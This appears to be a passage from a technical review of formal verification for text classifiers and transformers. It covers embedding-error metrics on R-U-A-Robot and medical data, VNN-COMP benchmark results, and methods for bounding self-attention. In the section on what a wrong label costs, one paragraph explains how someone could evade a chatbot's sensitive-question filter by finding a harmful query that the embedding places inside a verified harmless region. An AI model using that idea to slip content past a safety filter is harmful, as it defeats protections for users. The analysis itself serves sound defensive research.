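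For V they reworded the negative sentences in the same ways as the positive ones, which gave 40,270 sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 12,709 for the medical data. The table shows the R-U-A-Robot results. The last column counts the negative rewordings that fell inside a box.

| Encoder | Training | Verifiability (%) | Generalisability (%) | Embedding error (%) | Boxes with an error | Negative rewordings inside |
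|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | Ordinary | 2.56 | 2.85 | 0.03 | 1 | 27 |
| Sentence-BERT | Adversarial | 15.92 | 19.00 | 0.03 | 1 | 72 |
| Sentence-BERT | Adversarial, filtered rewordings | 21.89 | 21.65 | 0.09 | 3 | 101 |
| S-GPT, 1.3 billion | Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| S-GPT, 1.3 billion | Adversarial | 11.27 | 12.80 | 0.06 | 2 | 27 |
| S-GPT, 2.7 billion | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
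| S-GPT, 2.7 billion | Adversarial | 11.63 | 13.52 | 0.03 | 1 | 18 |

On the medical data, the embedding error was zero for every encoder, with and without filtering. Verifiability ranged from 11.02% to 73.47%, and generalisability from 13.47% to 70.60%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that embedding errors exist but do not seem severe in practice, and that a developer could in theory remove the few affected boxes.

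This is too optimistic. The figures were apparently calculated by counting errors only in boxes that Marabou proved, then dividing by all 3,400 boxes. A network with no proved boxes would therefore have an embedding error of zero, and both S-GPT classifiers with ordinary training have only about 12 proved boxes each. As a share of proved boxes, the errors for Sentence-BERT are roughly 1 in 87 with ordinary training, 1 in 541 with adversarial training and 3 in 744 with filtering. These rates are still low, but they are 5 to 40 times the published ones.

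Counting only proved boxes also leaves out most of what the metric should measure about the embedding. If a box contains a negative sentence that the classifier labels correctly, the proof fails and the box is not counted. The count therefore includes only negative sentences that the classifier gets wrong. The unproved boxes, at least 78% of the total, may contain any number of negative sentences. These can be counted without a verifier by checking which vectors lie in which boxes.

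A bigger omission is that V contains only rewordings of negative sentences, although Casadio and colleagues write that embedding error tests both assumptions at once. When Vicuna turns a positive sentence into a negative one, the result lies in the box by construction and never enters V. So the metric would not count the question about enjoying conversation, the example that introduces the problem. This is how the paper can report an embedding error of at most 0.09% for R-U-A-Robot even though its annotators rejected the label of 20% to 24% of Vicuna's rewordings.

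The zeros in the medical results also depend on how difficult the negative sentences were. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), which tests what sentence embeddings encode about the propositions in a sentence, warns that easy negatives can make classification accuracy misleadingly high, and builds hard ones to avoid this. Hard negatives would help here too. Many non-medical questions are probably nowhere near a medical one, so their absence from the boxes is weak evidence that the embedding separates close cases.

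R-U-A-Robot has harder negatives. Some of the negative rewordings in the boxes were "You a chump" and "You a liar", from "Are you a chump?" and "Are you a liar". Each differs by one word from "You a robot", which is "Are you a robot?" with its first word deleted. Another was the question about a computer with feelings. The dataset labels its original as negative, although it asks whether "you" are a computer or a human, so the label may be wrong rather than the embedding. The dataset also labels "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but the rewording programs scramble positive sentences in much the same way and keep them positive, so no embedding could satisfy both rules.

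Filtering did not reduce the embedding error. With Sentence-BERT, the number of affected boxes rose from one to three, perhaps because Marabou verified more boxes, so more could be counted as affected. These counts are too small to support a firmer conclusion.

### What a wrong label costs

Whether these errors matter depends on what the filter does with a sentence. Missed questions lower its recall (the share of sensitive questions caught), and false alarms lower its precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Casadio and colleagues swap the two definitions in a footnote, but they use the standard ones in their discussion, where higher recall means fewer missed questions.

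The balance between recall and precision depends on the encoder. After ordinary training, recall on reworded R-U-A-Robot test sentences was 72% with Sentence-BERT, 67% with the smaller S-GPT model and 70% with the larger one. Precision was about 95% with all three. After adversarial training, Sentence-BERT reached 95% recall and 81% precision. The S-GPT models reached about 99% recall, but their precision fell to 61% and 58%. On the medical data, Sentence-BERT had 95% recall and 92% precision after adversarial training.

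A recall of 99% on reworded sentences may not be desirable. If the annotators' rejection rates apply to this test set, 6% to 10% of the sentences labeled positive no longer deserve that label. A classifier that judged every sentence correctly would then have a measured recall of only 90% to 94%, so the S-GPT classifiers, which exceed that, must be labeling some sentences positive that people would call negative.

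For a filter that catches sensitive questions, this is mostly a nuisance. If the filter stops the question about enjoying conversation, the user gets an irrelevant statement that the chatbot is a language model. A proof does rule out missed questions, but only inside the proved boxes.

The danger is greater if a developer verifies regions of harmless sentences and lets everything in them through. Suppose a box encloses questions about which cheese to serve with a glass of wine, and the embedding places "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" in the same box. The proof would then guarantee that the medical question gets past the filter. A low embedding error would do little to stop someone trying to evade the filter, because they would search for such sentences and need only one.

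## Text problems in the verifier competition

Casadio and three co-authors also turned their boxes into a benchmark, safeNLP, for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Several teams tune their tools to the competition's benchmarks, so the benchmarks are a good guide to what verifiers must support. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 benchmarks from the 2026 competition, and safeNLP is the only one of them about text.

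The organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 18 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

### What the file formats can express

Each query consists of two files and a time limit. The network comes in ONNX, a standard format that stores it as a graph of operations with their weights. The property comes in VNN-LIB, a small language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if nothing fits the description. For the toy network and the word "good" with ε = 0.2, the file would contain these constraints:

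0.8 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.2, 0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7, score ≤ 0.

A box is therefore easy to write down, with two limits per dimension. A list of allowed words is harder. The competition's rules let a file give alternatives, each with its own constraints, so each allowed word's vector can be written as a box of zero width. This works when only one word can change. But each alternative has to describe a whole text, so the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with nine options per word would need 9²⁰ alternatives. A query also constrains a fixed set of inputs, so texts of different lengths need padding or separate queries.

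When VNN-LIB can't express something, benchmark designers often build it into the network. The property in one power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines, so the designers added layers that compute them. The linear layer described earlier, which turns a zonotope into a box, is another example.

A benchmark called SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas as networks whose inputs range from 0 to 1, and a constraint on a second output restricts each input to exactly 0 or 1. For example, ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them, so requiring it to be at most zero leaves only those two values. A text benchmark could use such inputs as switches that choose one vector from each word's list, which would remove the non-word vectors from the query. Four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU queries in 2026, but the largest formulas have 100 variables, while the 20-word sentence would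 need 180 switches feeding into a real classifier.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes some of these limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, it can express linear arithmetic constraints, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and properties that involve several networks, which version 1.0 could not. It should therefore be able to describe the sloping sides of a zonotope directly. Not all tools fully support it yet. Four of the 2026 benchmarks were available only in version 2.0, and two to five tools produced results on each.

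### The safeNLP benchmark

safeNLP entered the competition in 2024, the year in its official name. That year's participants included CORA, Marabou, NeVer2 and nnenum, all of which list safeNLP among their benchmarks in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and αβ-CROWN, which entered every benchmark. CORA and nnenum entered it again in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and αβ-CROWN and PyRAT entered everything. In 2026, all thirteen tools in the competition ran on it.

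The benchmark has two networks, one for R-U-A-Robot and one for the medical questions, both trained adversarially inside the boxes. Its designers picked 1,080 boxes at random and set a time limit of 20 seconds for each. The tool must prove that the whole box belongs to the positive class or find a vector in it that doesn't. These are the results for 2026:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Solved (%) |
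|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100.0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 0 | 96.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | 89.2 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 0 | 86.8 |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 0 | 83.2 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 0 | 83.1 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 | 77.9 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 0 | 76.2 |
| n2v | 161 | 644 | 0 | 74.5 |
| ACT | 139 | 585 | 0 | 67.0 |
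| SobolBox | 0 | 203 | 0 | 18.8 |
| Agate | 162 | 0 | 661 | 15.0 |

Casadio and colleagues' experiments didn't show how many of the unproved boxes contained counterexamples. Results from αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck show that 61% of the safeNLP boxes contain one, so a better verifier can't prove more boxes. Only different boxes, a different embedding or a different classifier could raise the number proved.

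But the organisers check a counterexample only by running the classifier on it, so the benchmark doesn't separate misclassified rewordings from vectors that no text produces. Either earns 10 points, so a tool that found all 662 counterexamples and proved nothing would get 61% of the maximum score. The counterexamples are also easy to find, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, found all of them with projected gradient descent. It then proved 161 boxes with CROWN-style linear bounds and no splitting, so safeNLP tests a verifier only on the other 257 proofs.

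safeNLP also caused most of the penalties for NeuralSAT (86 of 94 in the regular track) and nnenum (54 of 58). Agate's developer traced its penalties to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT's may have a similar cause, since its 573 valid counterexamples and 86 penalties add up to 659, just under the true total. Rounding is one possible explanation. The 2026 rules no longer allow a counterexample to lie even slightly outside the input region, and some of these boxes may be very narrow. Rounding had already caused trouble in 2025, when the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that were counterexamples on one machine but not on another.

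The benchmark includes only the small ReLU classifier that runs on the language model's output, not the language model. Each classifier network has 4,226 parameters, and the Sentence-BERT encoder that produced the vectors has about 5,200 times as many.

### Images and vision transformers

The image benchmarks in the same competition are much larger:

| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Tools with results | Best tool solved (%) |
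|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4 thousand | 30 | 1,080 | 13 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 9 | 80.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 8 | 89.0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 4 | 100.0 |
| ViT | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 200 | 6 | 61.5, leaving out ACT |

The percentages don't reliably show which benchmarks are harder, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude queries that simple linear bounds could already prove, while safeNLP's boxes are a random sample. Still, the number of parameters clearly isn't the main obstacle. αβ-CROWN solved every VGGNet16 query, some of which change only a few pixels, but only 123 of the 200 ViT queries, even though the ViT networks are almost 2,000 times smaller. Two tools solved 20 of the 21 queries in another benchmark, cGAN, which includes vision transformers in networks of up to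 68 million parameters, though those networks have only five inputs.

ViT is the benchmark most relevant to language models, because its networks are transformers, which use self-attention. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify small colour pictures. The αβ-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept the networks shallow and replaced layer normalisation with the simpler batch normalisation to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

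ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT queries. That would be remarkable if correct, since ACT solved 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, but Ladner and colleagues don't comment on it. The benchmark can't confirm the result, because its designers removed nearly every picture for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would probably get the same score, and the designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

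A false proof on ViT has happened before. Brix and colleagues report that the αβ-CROWN team found an error in the version of Marabou that competed in 2024. That version passed ViT queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report no counterexample when one should have existed. Marabou is not among the ranked tools for 2025 or 2026.

Verifiers vary widely in which language-model operations they support. αβ-CROWN's developers list support for transformers, recurrent networks and general computation graphs, and PyRAT's developers list support for transformers, recurrent networks and softmax. NNV covers recurrent and graph networks. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and nnenum is also built for ReLU networks. Any of these tools can run on safeNLP, because it requires only one layer of ReLUs.

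### What the competition rewards

A tool can therefore get full marks on the competition's text problems without supporting attention, word lists or an encoder. safeNLP is one of 24 benchmarks in the regular track, so it makes up about 4% of the maximum score.

There is only weak evidence that the competition steers developers away from text. A benchmark needs only one vote from a participating team to count in the extended track, and every benchmark got at least one in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In 2026, at least half the teams voted safeNLP into the regular track. Nothing in the competition reports suggests that anyone proposed a harder text benchmark and had it turned down. The αβ-CROWN team also built support for transformers and proposed the ViT benchmark.

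A more likely explanation is that few people who work on text propose benchmarks. People who also build verifiers proposed at least 14 of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, and most of those concern images or control systems. Outsiders do have some incentive to take part, since VNN-COMP offers short papers in conference proceedings to benchmark designers as well as tool developers. Building a tool for a new kind of problem may also have become easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it finished second overall.

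### Networks with known answers

Most competition benchmarks don't come with correct answers, so if no tool finds a counterexample, nobody can be sure that a claimed proof is right. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this problem by using networks that are robust by design. They wrote nine programs to generate these networks, each meant to make verification difficult in a different way.

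One program uses pairs of neurons that can each be inactive but never both at once. For example, if x runs from −1 to 1, then ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(−x + 0.1) can each be zero, but the larger of the two is always at least 0.1. A verifier that bounds them separately can't rule out that both are zero, so it has to split the problem into cases or track how the two neurons are related.

Two of the programs build attention layers. The input is a sequence of token vectors, and each coordinate can change by at most ε. In the softmax version, Troxell and colleagues calculate how far such a change can move any class's score and give the correct class a lead of more than twice that amount. For example, if no score can move by more than 0.3, a lead of 1 cannot fall below 0.4. The other version uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler normalised product. In that version, one token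 gets at least ρ times as much weight as all the others together. With ρ = 9, it keeps at least 90% of the weight, so the output stays close to that token's value vector.

They ran five verifiers on 225 networks, with up to 600 seconds for each:

| Verifier | Softmax attention (of 17) | Linear attention (of 18) | All networks (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 17 | 18 | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 17 | 18 | 188 |
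| PyRAT | 17 | 0 | 160 |
| Marabou | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 105 |

All the tools ran without a graphics processor, which probably put αβ-CROWN at a disadvantage.

Several tools reported counterexamples where none exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, for example when ε was 99.9% of the exact safe radius. They also tested networks with ε above the safe radius, where a counterexample must exist, and one popular verifier reported some of them as robust. The cause was a bug in how the verifier handled alternatives in the output constraints, which its developers have since fixed. Anyone who writes word lists as alternatives in the input constraints would depend on similar code.

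All the zeros for attention networks in the table come from tools that couldn't process the network. Every tool that could process one type of attention proved every network of that type. So the immediate obstacle for Marabou and nnenum, and for PyRAT on linear attention, is missing support rather than loose bounds.

But these networks are probably much easier than trained ones. Each has a single attention layer, and Troxell and colleagues' own proof of robustness relies on rough bounds, so the correct class needs a large lead. NeuralSAT proved all 35 of them but only 63 of the 200 ViT queries, which use trained networks with several layers. The attention tests also use ε-cubes around token vectors, so the embedding gap remains.

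## Verifying through self-attention

The sentence-level proofs described so far cover only the small classifier that follows the encoder. To include the encoder, a verifier has to bound self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to mix information between words. Since 2020, several groups have built verifiers that do this. Their proofs cover the network from the word vectors to the answer, but so far only for small transformers.

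### What attention computes

A transformer layer receives one vector per word, or per piece of a word. It multiplies each vector xᵢ by three matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. An attention head then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ), yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where d is the number of coordinates in a query. The score sᵢⱼ determines how much word i draws on word j. The softmax turns the scores into the weights aᵢⱼ, and the output yᵢ is a weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several heads side by side and adds their combined output to the original vectors. It then normalises the result, passes each vector through a small ReLU network, and adds and normalises again.

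The matrix multiplications and additions are linear, and the ReLUs are piecewise linear. Four steps are neither:

- The scores multiply queries by keys, and both can depend on the changed words.
- The softmax takes exponentials and divides by their sum.
- The output multiplies weights by values, and again both can vary.
- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, which is linear, and then divides by their standard deviation, which involves squares, a square root and a division.

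### Four planes around a product

Suppose a query coordinate x lies in [1, 3] and a key coordinate y lies in [−1, 2]. Then x − 1 and y + 1 are never negative, so (x − 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ −x + y + 1. The other combinations of limits give three more planes:

| Plane | Role | Value at (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −x + y + 1 | Lower bound | −0.5 |
| 2x + 3y − 6 | Lower bound | −0.5 |
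| 2x + y − 2 (plane A) | Upper bound | 2.5 |
| −x + 3y + 3 (plane B) | Upper bound | 2.5 |

The true product at (2, 0.5) is 1, so the planes leave a slack of 1.5 on each side. At the centre, the slack is always the half-width of x's range times the half-width of y's range, here 1 × 1.5. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the slack to a quarter, and fixing either factor removes it.

Over the whole rectangle, the planes give bounds of −3 and 6, no better than interval arithmetic. They become useful when x and y depend on the same input. Suppose a single number t between −1 and 1 describes the change to a word, with x = 2 + t and y = 0.5 − 1.5t. The product is then at most about 2.04. Substituting the formulas for x and y into plane A gives 2.5 + 0.5t, so the upper bound is 3. Plane B gives 2.5 − 5.5t, so a verifier that picks it gets an upper bound of 8, worse than the 6 from intervals.

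This slack adds up quickly because a score is a sum of d products. If a head has 64 coordinates and every query and key coordinate can move by 0.5 in either direction, the slacks at the centre add up to 16, and dividing by √64 leaves 2. When two words each have a weight of 0.5, an error of up to 2 in either direction in one score can move that word's weight anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. The head then multiplies the values by these weights and sums over all words, and the layer combines the heads, so each output contains slack from every word and head. If this makes the ranges twice as wide in the next layer, the slack in that layer's products is four times as large.

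When only one word changes, depth also matters because the planes are exact for products with at least one fixed factor, and nearly all of the first layer's attention products have one. Consider a layer with four heads of 64 coordinates and a text of 32 words. Leaving out the divisions, attention computes 524,288 products. In the first layer, only 8,448 of them have two uncertain factors: 256 score products that multiply the changed word's query by its own key, and 8,192 products that multiply an uncertain weight by the changed word's value. After that layer, every position depends on the changed word, so all 524,288 products in the second layer can have slack.

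### Linear bounds for a whole transformer

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the earliest of these verifiers. It extends CROWN, which encloses each operation between linear functions and substitutes backwards. POPQORN searches for its planes by gradient descent, but Shi and colleagues use fixed formulas, which are much faster to compute. They always use plane A as the upper bound and prove that no other plane leaves less volume between itself and the product. Plane B leaves the same volume because the two planes have the same height at the centre, so by this measure the choice between them is arbitrary.

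For the softmax, the method bounds the exponential from above by the straight line between its endpoints and from below by a tangent. The tangent must stay positive, because the exponentials appear in a denominator and a range that includes zero would make the quotient unbounded. For a score s between −2 and 2, the tangent at 0 is s + 1, which is negative below −1. The method therefore moves the point of contact to just below −1, which keeps the line positive but makes it loose at high scores. It bounds the reciprocal of the sum in a similar way and treats the division as another product.

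Layer normalisation can be bounded in the same way, with linear upper and lower bounds on the square and the square root. But if the standard deviation can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, dividing by it multiplies the vector by anything from 1 to 10, so the bounds become loose. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their main models, which makes the normalisation linear. This tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same, but the proofs apply to a modified transformer.

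Substituting backwards through attention is slow because every position depends on every other one. The method therefore works forwards inside attention layers, writing each bound directly as a linear function of the changed words' vectors. On small test models, this mix took about 25 seconds per example and gave almost the same certified radii as working backwards throughout, which took 140 to 180 seconds. Working forwards throughout took about 13 seconds but gave clearly smaller radii.

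The main models had one to three layers and four heads, with 256 numbers per word. They classified restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, or film reviews from SST, as positive or negative. The table gives average certified radii as straight-line distances, and the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the predicted label when it replaces the original word.

| Task | Layers | IBP, one word | Linear bounds, one word | Nearest label-changing word | Linear bounds, two words |
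|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.290 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.078 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.035 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.229 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.149 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.083 |

Each figure is an average over only ten correctly classified sentences, of at most 32 words for the one-word tests and 16 for the two-word tests, but the trend is clear. Going from one layer to three shrinks the certified radius by a factor of 6.7 on Yelp and 2.6 on SST, while the nearest label-changing word stays at about the same distance. The deeper networks are hardly easier to fool with real words, so the accumulated slack in the bounds probably explains most of the decline. These experiments can't rule out that the deeper networks are easier to fool with vectors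 that belong to no word. With IBP, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer, which makes the method useless here without certified training.

Allowing a second word to change roughly halves the radius, much as La Malfa and colleagues found for convolutional networks.

The radii seem to reflect which words the network relies on. On SST, whose phrases have sentiment labels, Shi and colleagues divided each word's certified radius by the length of its vector, then picked the word with the smallest scaled radius in each of 100 sentences. These words had an average sentiment strength of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.47 for words picked by the size of the gradient. The words with the largest scaled radii averaged 0.01, so nearly all were neutral. This test used a one-layer model, where the bounds are tightest.

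As in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, changes to one word didn't require a verifier. Shi and colleagues found the nearest word that changes the label by running the network on every word in the vocabulary, which already gives an exact answer for all single-word replacements.

### Keeping track of the softmax

The softmax weights must add up to 1, but Shi and colleagues' linear bounds don't enforce this, so they can allow every word to have a high weight at once. DeepT, introduced in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), enforces the sum and replaces the linear bounds with multi-norm zonotopes. In an ordinary zonotope, each shared term varies independently between −1 and 1, which suits an ε-cube. In the multi-norm version, a group of terms can share a single limit, for example on the sum of their squares, which suits a round ball around a word.

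Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, improved the softmax bounds. Earlier methods replace the exponentials with lines and then the reciprocal with another line, so the errors from the two steps compound. Wei and colleagues instead combine curved bounds on the steps and use a tangent plane only once, at the end. They also derive some of their bounds from the logarithm of the softmax, which is easier to bound tightly.

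Take the case of two words whose scores differ by d, with d between −2 and 2. The weight of one word is 1/(1 + eᵈ), which is exactly 0.5 at d = 0. Their formulas give these bounds at that point:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved bounds on exponential and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved bounds through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

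The earlier linear upper bound is looser than the interval bound because it relies on a tangent that had to stay positive. A tangent plane at d = 0 touches the curved bound there, so the verifier can return to linear bounds without losing the improvement at that point.

This made a large difference on image networks with attention. For a medium-sized network on handwritten digits, the share of certified images rose from 30.0% to 71.6% when pixels could change by up to 5/256. The improvement was much smaller on text. Wei and colleagues tested a transformer with 74% accuracy on SST-2, a two-class version of SST, and let the input sentence's embedding vary within an ε-cube.

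| ε | Certified with earlier linear bounds (%) | Certified with best new bounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.04 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 0.06 | 56.6 | 57.6 |
| 0.10 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| 0.14 | 31.8 | 34.0 |
| 0.16 | 26.4 | 28.2 |

The largest gain is 2.2 points. At the two smallest radii, every version certified the same share, which suggests that the remaining proofs did not fail because of the softmax bounds. Even the earlier bounds are fairly tight when the range of scores is narrow. The failures may come from the products, or from inputs in the cube that change the answer.

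Another way to avoid the softmax is to train a transformer without one. *Are Transformers More Robust? Towards Exact Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2023) replaces it with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function that also produces weights adding up to 1. Attention still multiplies variables together, so the verification problem has quadratic constraints. A solver can find an exact answer, but this approach does not scale as well as linear bounds.

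### Turning the choice of plane into a ReLU

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, return to the choice between planes A and B. Both are valid upper bounds on xy, so taking the smaller of the two at each point gives a better bound than either alone. But the resulting surface has a crease, and a verifier that kept both planes for every product would have to track exponentially many combinations.

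The crease can be written as a ReLU:

min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

If A is the smaller plane, A − B is negative, so the ReLU is zero and the formula gives A. If B is smaller, the ReLU passes A − B through and the formula gives A − (A − B) = B. The transformer being verified contains no such ReLU, but Liu and colleagues introduce one in the bound because research on ordinary networks has produced many ways to enclose a ReLU between lines.

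Since the formula subtracts the ReLU, an upper bound on the product needs only a lower bound on the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. This gives

xy ≤ A − α(A − B) = (1 − α)A + αB.

The result is a single plane, so the rest of the verifier can process it as before. The plane is A, which Shi and colleagues chose, when α = 0, and it tilts towards B as α increases, reaching it at α = 1. A matching formula combines the two lower planes.

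In the example with x = 2 + t and y = 0.5 − 1.5t, the mixed plane becomes 2.5 + (0.5 − 6α)t. At α = 1/12 the terms in t cancel, and the upper bound is 2.5 for every t:

| Upper bound on xy | Largest value allowed |
|---|---|
| Plane B (α = 1) | 8 |
| Intervals | 6 |
| Plane A (α = 0) | 3 |
| Mixed plane (α = 1/12) | 2.5 |
| Mixed planes, after splitting the range of t at 0 | 2.25 |
| True maximum | 2.04 |

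No value of α brings the bound below 2.5, because both planes have that height at t = 0. Splitting the artificial ReLU into its two cases would not help either, since it would only recover the crease exactly, and the crease is also at 2.5. To reduce the bound, the verifier has to split the range of the input or of one of the factors, as in the second-to-last row of the table. The ReLU trick therefore lets the verifier choose good lines, as in ReLU verification, but does not make the verification complete.

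Their tool, BuFFeT, comes in two versions. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, always sets α to 0 or 1, following the rule DeepPoly uses for ordinary ReLUs. If the input of the ReLU ranges from l to u, the rule picks the slope that leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU, which is 0 if the negative part of the range is longer and 1 if the positive part is.

With the published formulas for l and u, this rule produces a tie for every product. The two planes agree at the centre of the rectangle, so the range of A − B is always symmetric about zero. In the example, A − B = 3x − 2y − 5, which runs from −6 to 6. The tool's results differ from those of Shi and colleagues, so the program must calculate the ranges differently or break ties in some way.

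The other version, o-BuFFeT, treats every α as a number to optimise. It computes a lower bound on the final margin, finds out how that bound would change with each α, and adjusts them all to reduce

log(1 + exp(−lower bound on the margin)).

This is the same kind of optimisation that trains a neural network, and it uses the same software. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, so the search can stop as soon as the bound is positive, which completes the proof. α-CROWN, part of the αβ-CROWN verifier, optimises the slopes for ordinary ReLUs in the same way.

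Liu and colleagues tested transformers with one, two, three and six layers, each with eight heads and 512 numbers per word, and a four-layer TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They used separate models for SST and Yelp, ten in total, and ran 1,400 queries. Each query changes the vector of a single word, and the radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. The main models again leave the division out of layer normalisation.

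With one layer, both versions certified about the same radii as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times as large. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. Larger gains in deeper models make sense because, when one word changes, a one-layer model has few score products in which both factors are uncertain, so a better plane can improve little.

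The optimised version takes much longer:

| Task and model | Shi and colleagues (s) | r-BuFFeT (s) | o-BuFFeT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

These are average times to find the largest provable radius on two graphics processors. Each optimisation step takes about as long as one run of the original method, so o-BuFFeT takes 34 to 97 times as long. The ratio does not grow with depth, which is encouraging for larger models, but 16 minutes is a long time to spend on one word of one sentence.

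o-BuFFeT did worse than the original method in only one query. It could avoid this by starting from α = 0, which reproduces the original bound, and keeping the best result. In one plotted run from a random start, it needed about 600 steps to match the original method. Liu and colleagues suggest the better starting point as future work.

The typical gain is less clear, because 3.6 is the largest improvement, not the average. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and measured the proven margin of the three-layer SST model. Optimising the planes raised the margin by 0.46% on average, Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. At a small radius, slack reduces the margin only slightly, so neither method can raise it much, and these small percentages are consistent with the larger gains in radius. The combined gain is close to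 the sum of the separate gains because the two methods tighten different steps.

### Bounding a whole head at once

All these methods bound one operation at a time, which makes the total bound looser in a way that better planes can't fix. Suppose a score contains the products t × t and t × (−t), with t between −1 and 1. Their sum is always zero. But the first product can be as large as 1 and the second as large as 0, so adding even perfect bounds on each gives an upper bound of 1.

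*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that this kind of loss affects every method that analyses a network one operation at a time, including linear bounds with any choice of slopes. Such a method adds up the worst cases of the separate operations, even when no single input produces them all. Optimising α, as o-BuFFeT does, can reduce the loss but can't eliminate it in general.

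Ataei's alternative bounds an entire attention head at once. It introduces a new variable for each product and arranges these variables in a matrix, with constraints that any true set of products must satisfy. In the example, t × t and t × (−t) use the same entry for t², so they cancel. The method represents the lower side of each exponential exactly and bounds the upper side with a straight line. The result is a conic program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

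The proof also limits how far the certificate can be from the true worst case. Halving the permitted change to the input reduces this gap to about a quarter but reduces the change in the output only to about half, so the certificate becomes nearly exact for small changes. Earlier verifiers for transformers have no such guarantee, so when they fail to prove robustness, we can't tell whether the network is fragile or the bounds are loose.

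Ataei tested the method on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each certificate covers only one direction of one head's output, and not the other heads, the layers after it or the model's final answer. The method also avoids having to bound layer normalisation by applying the changes to the vectors after that step.

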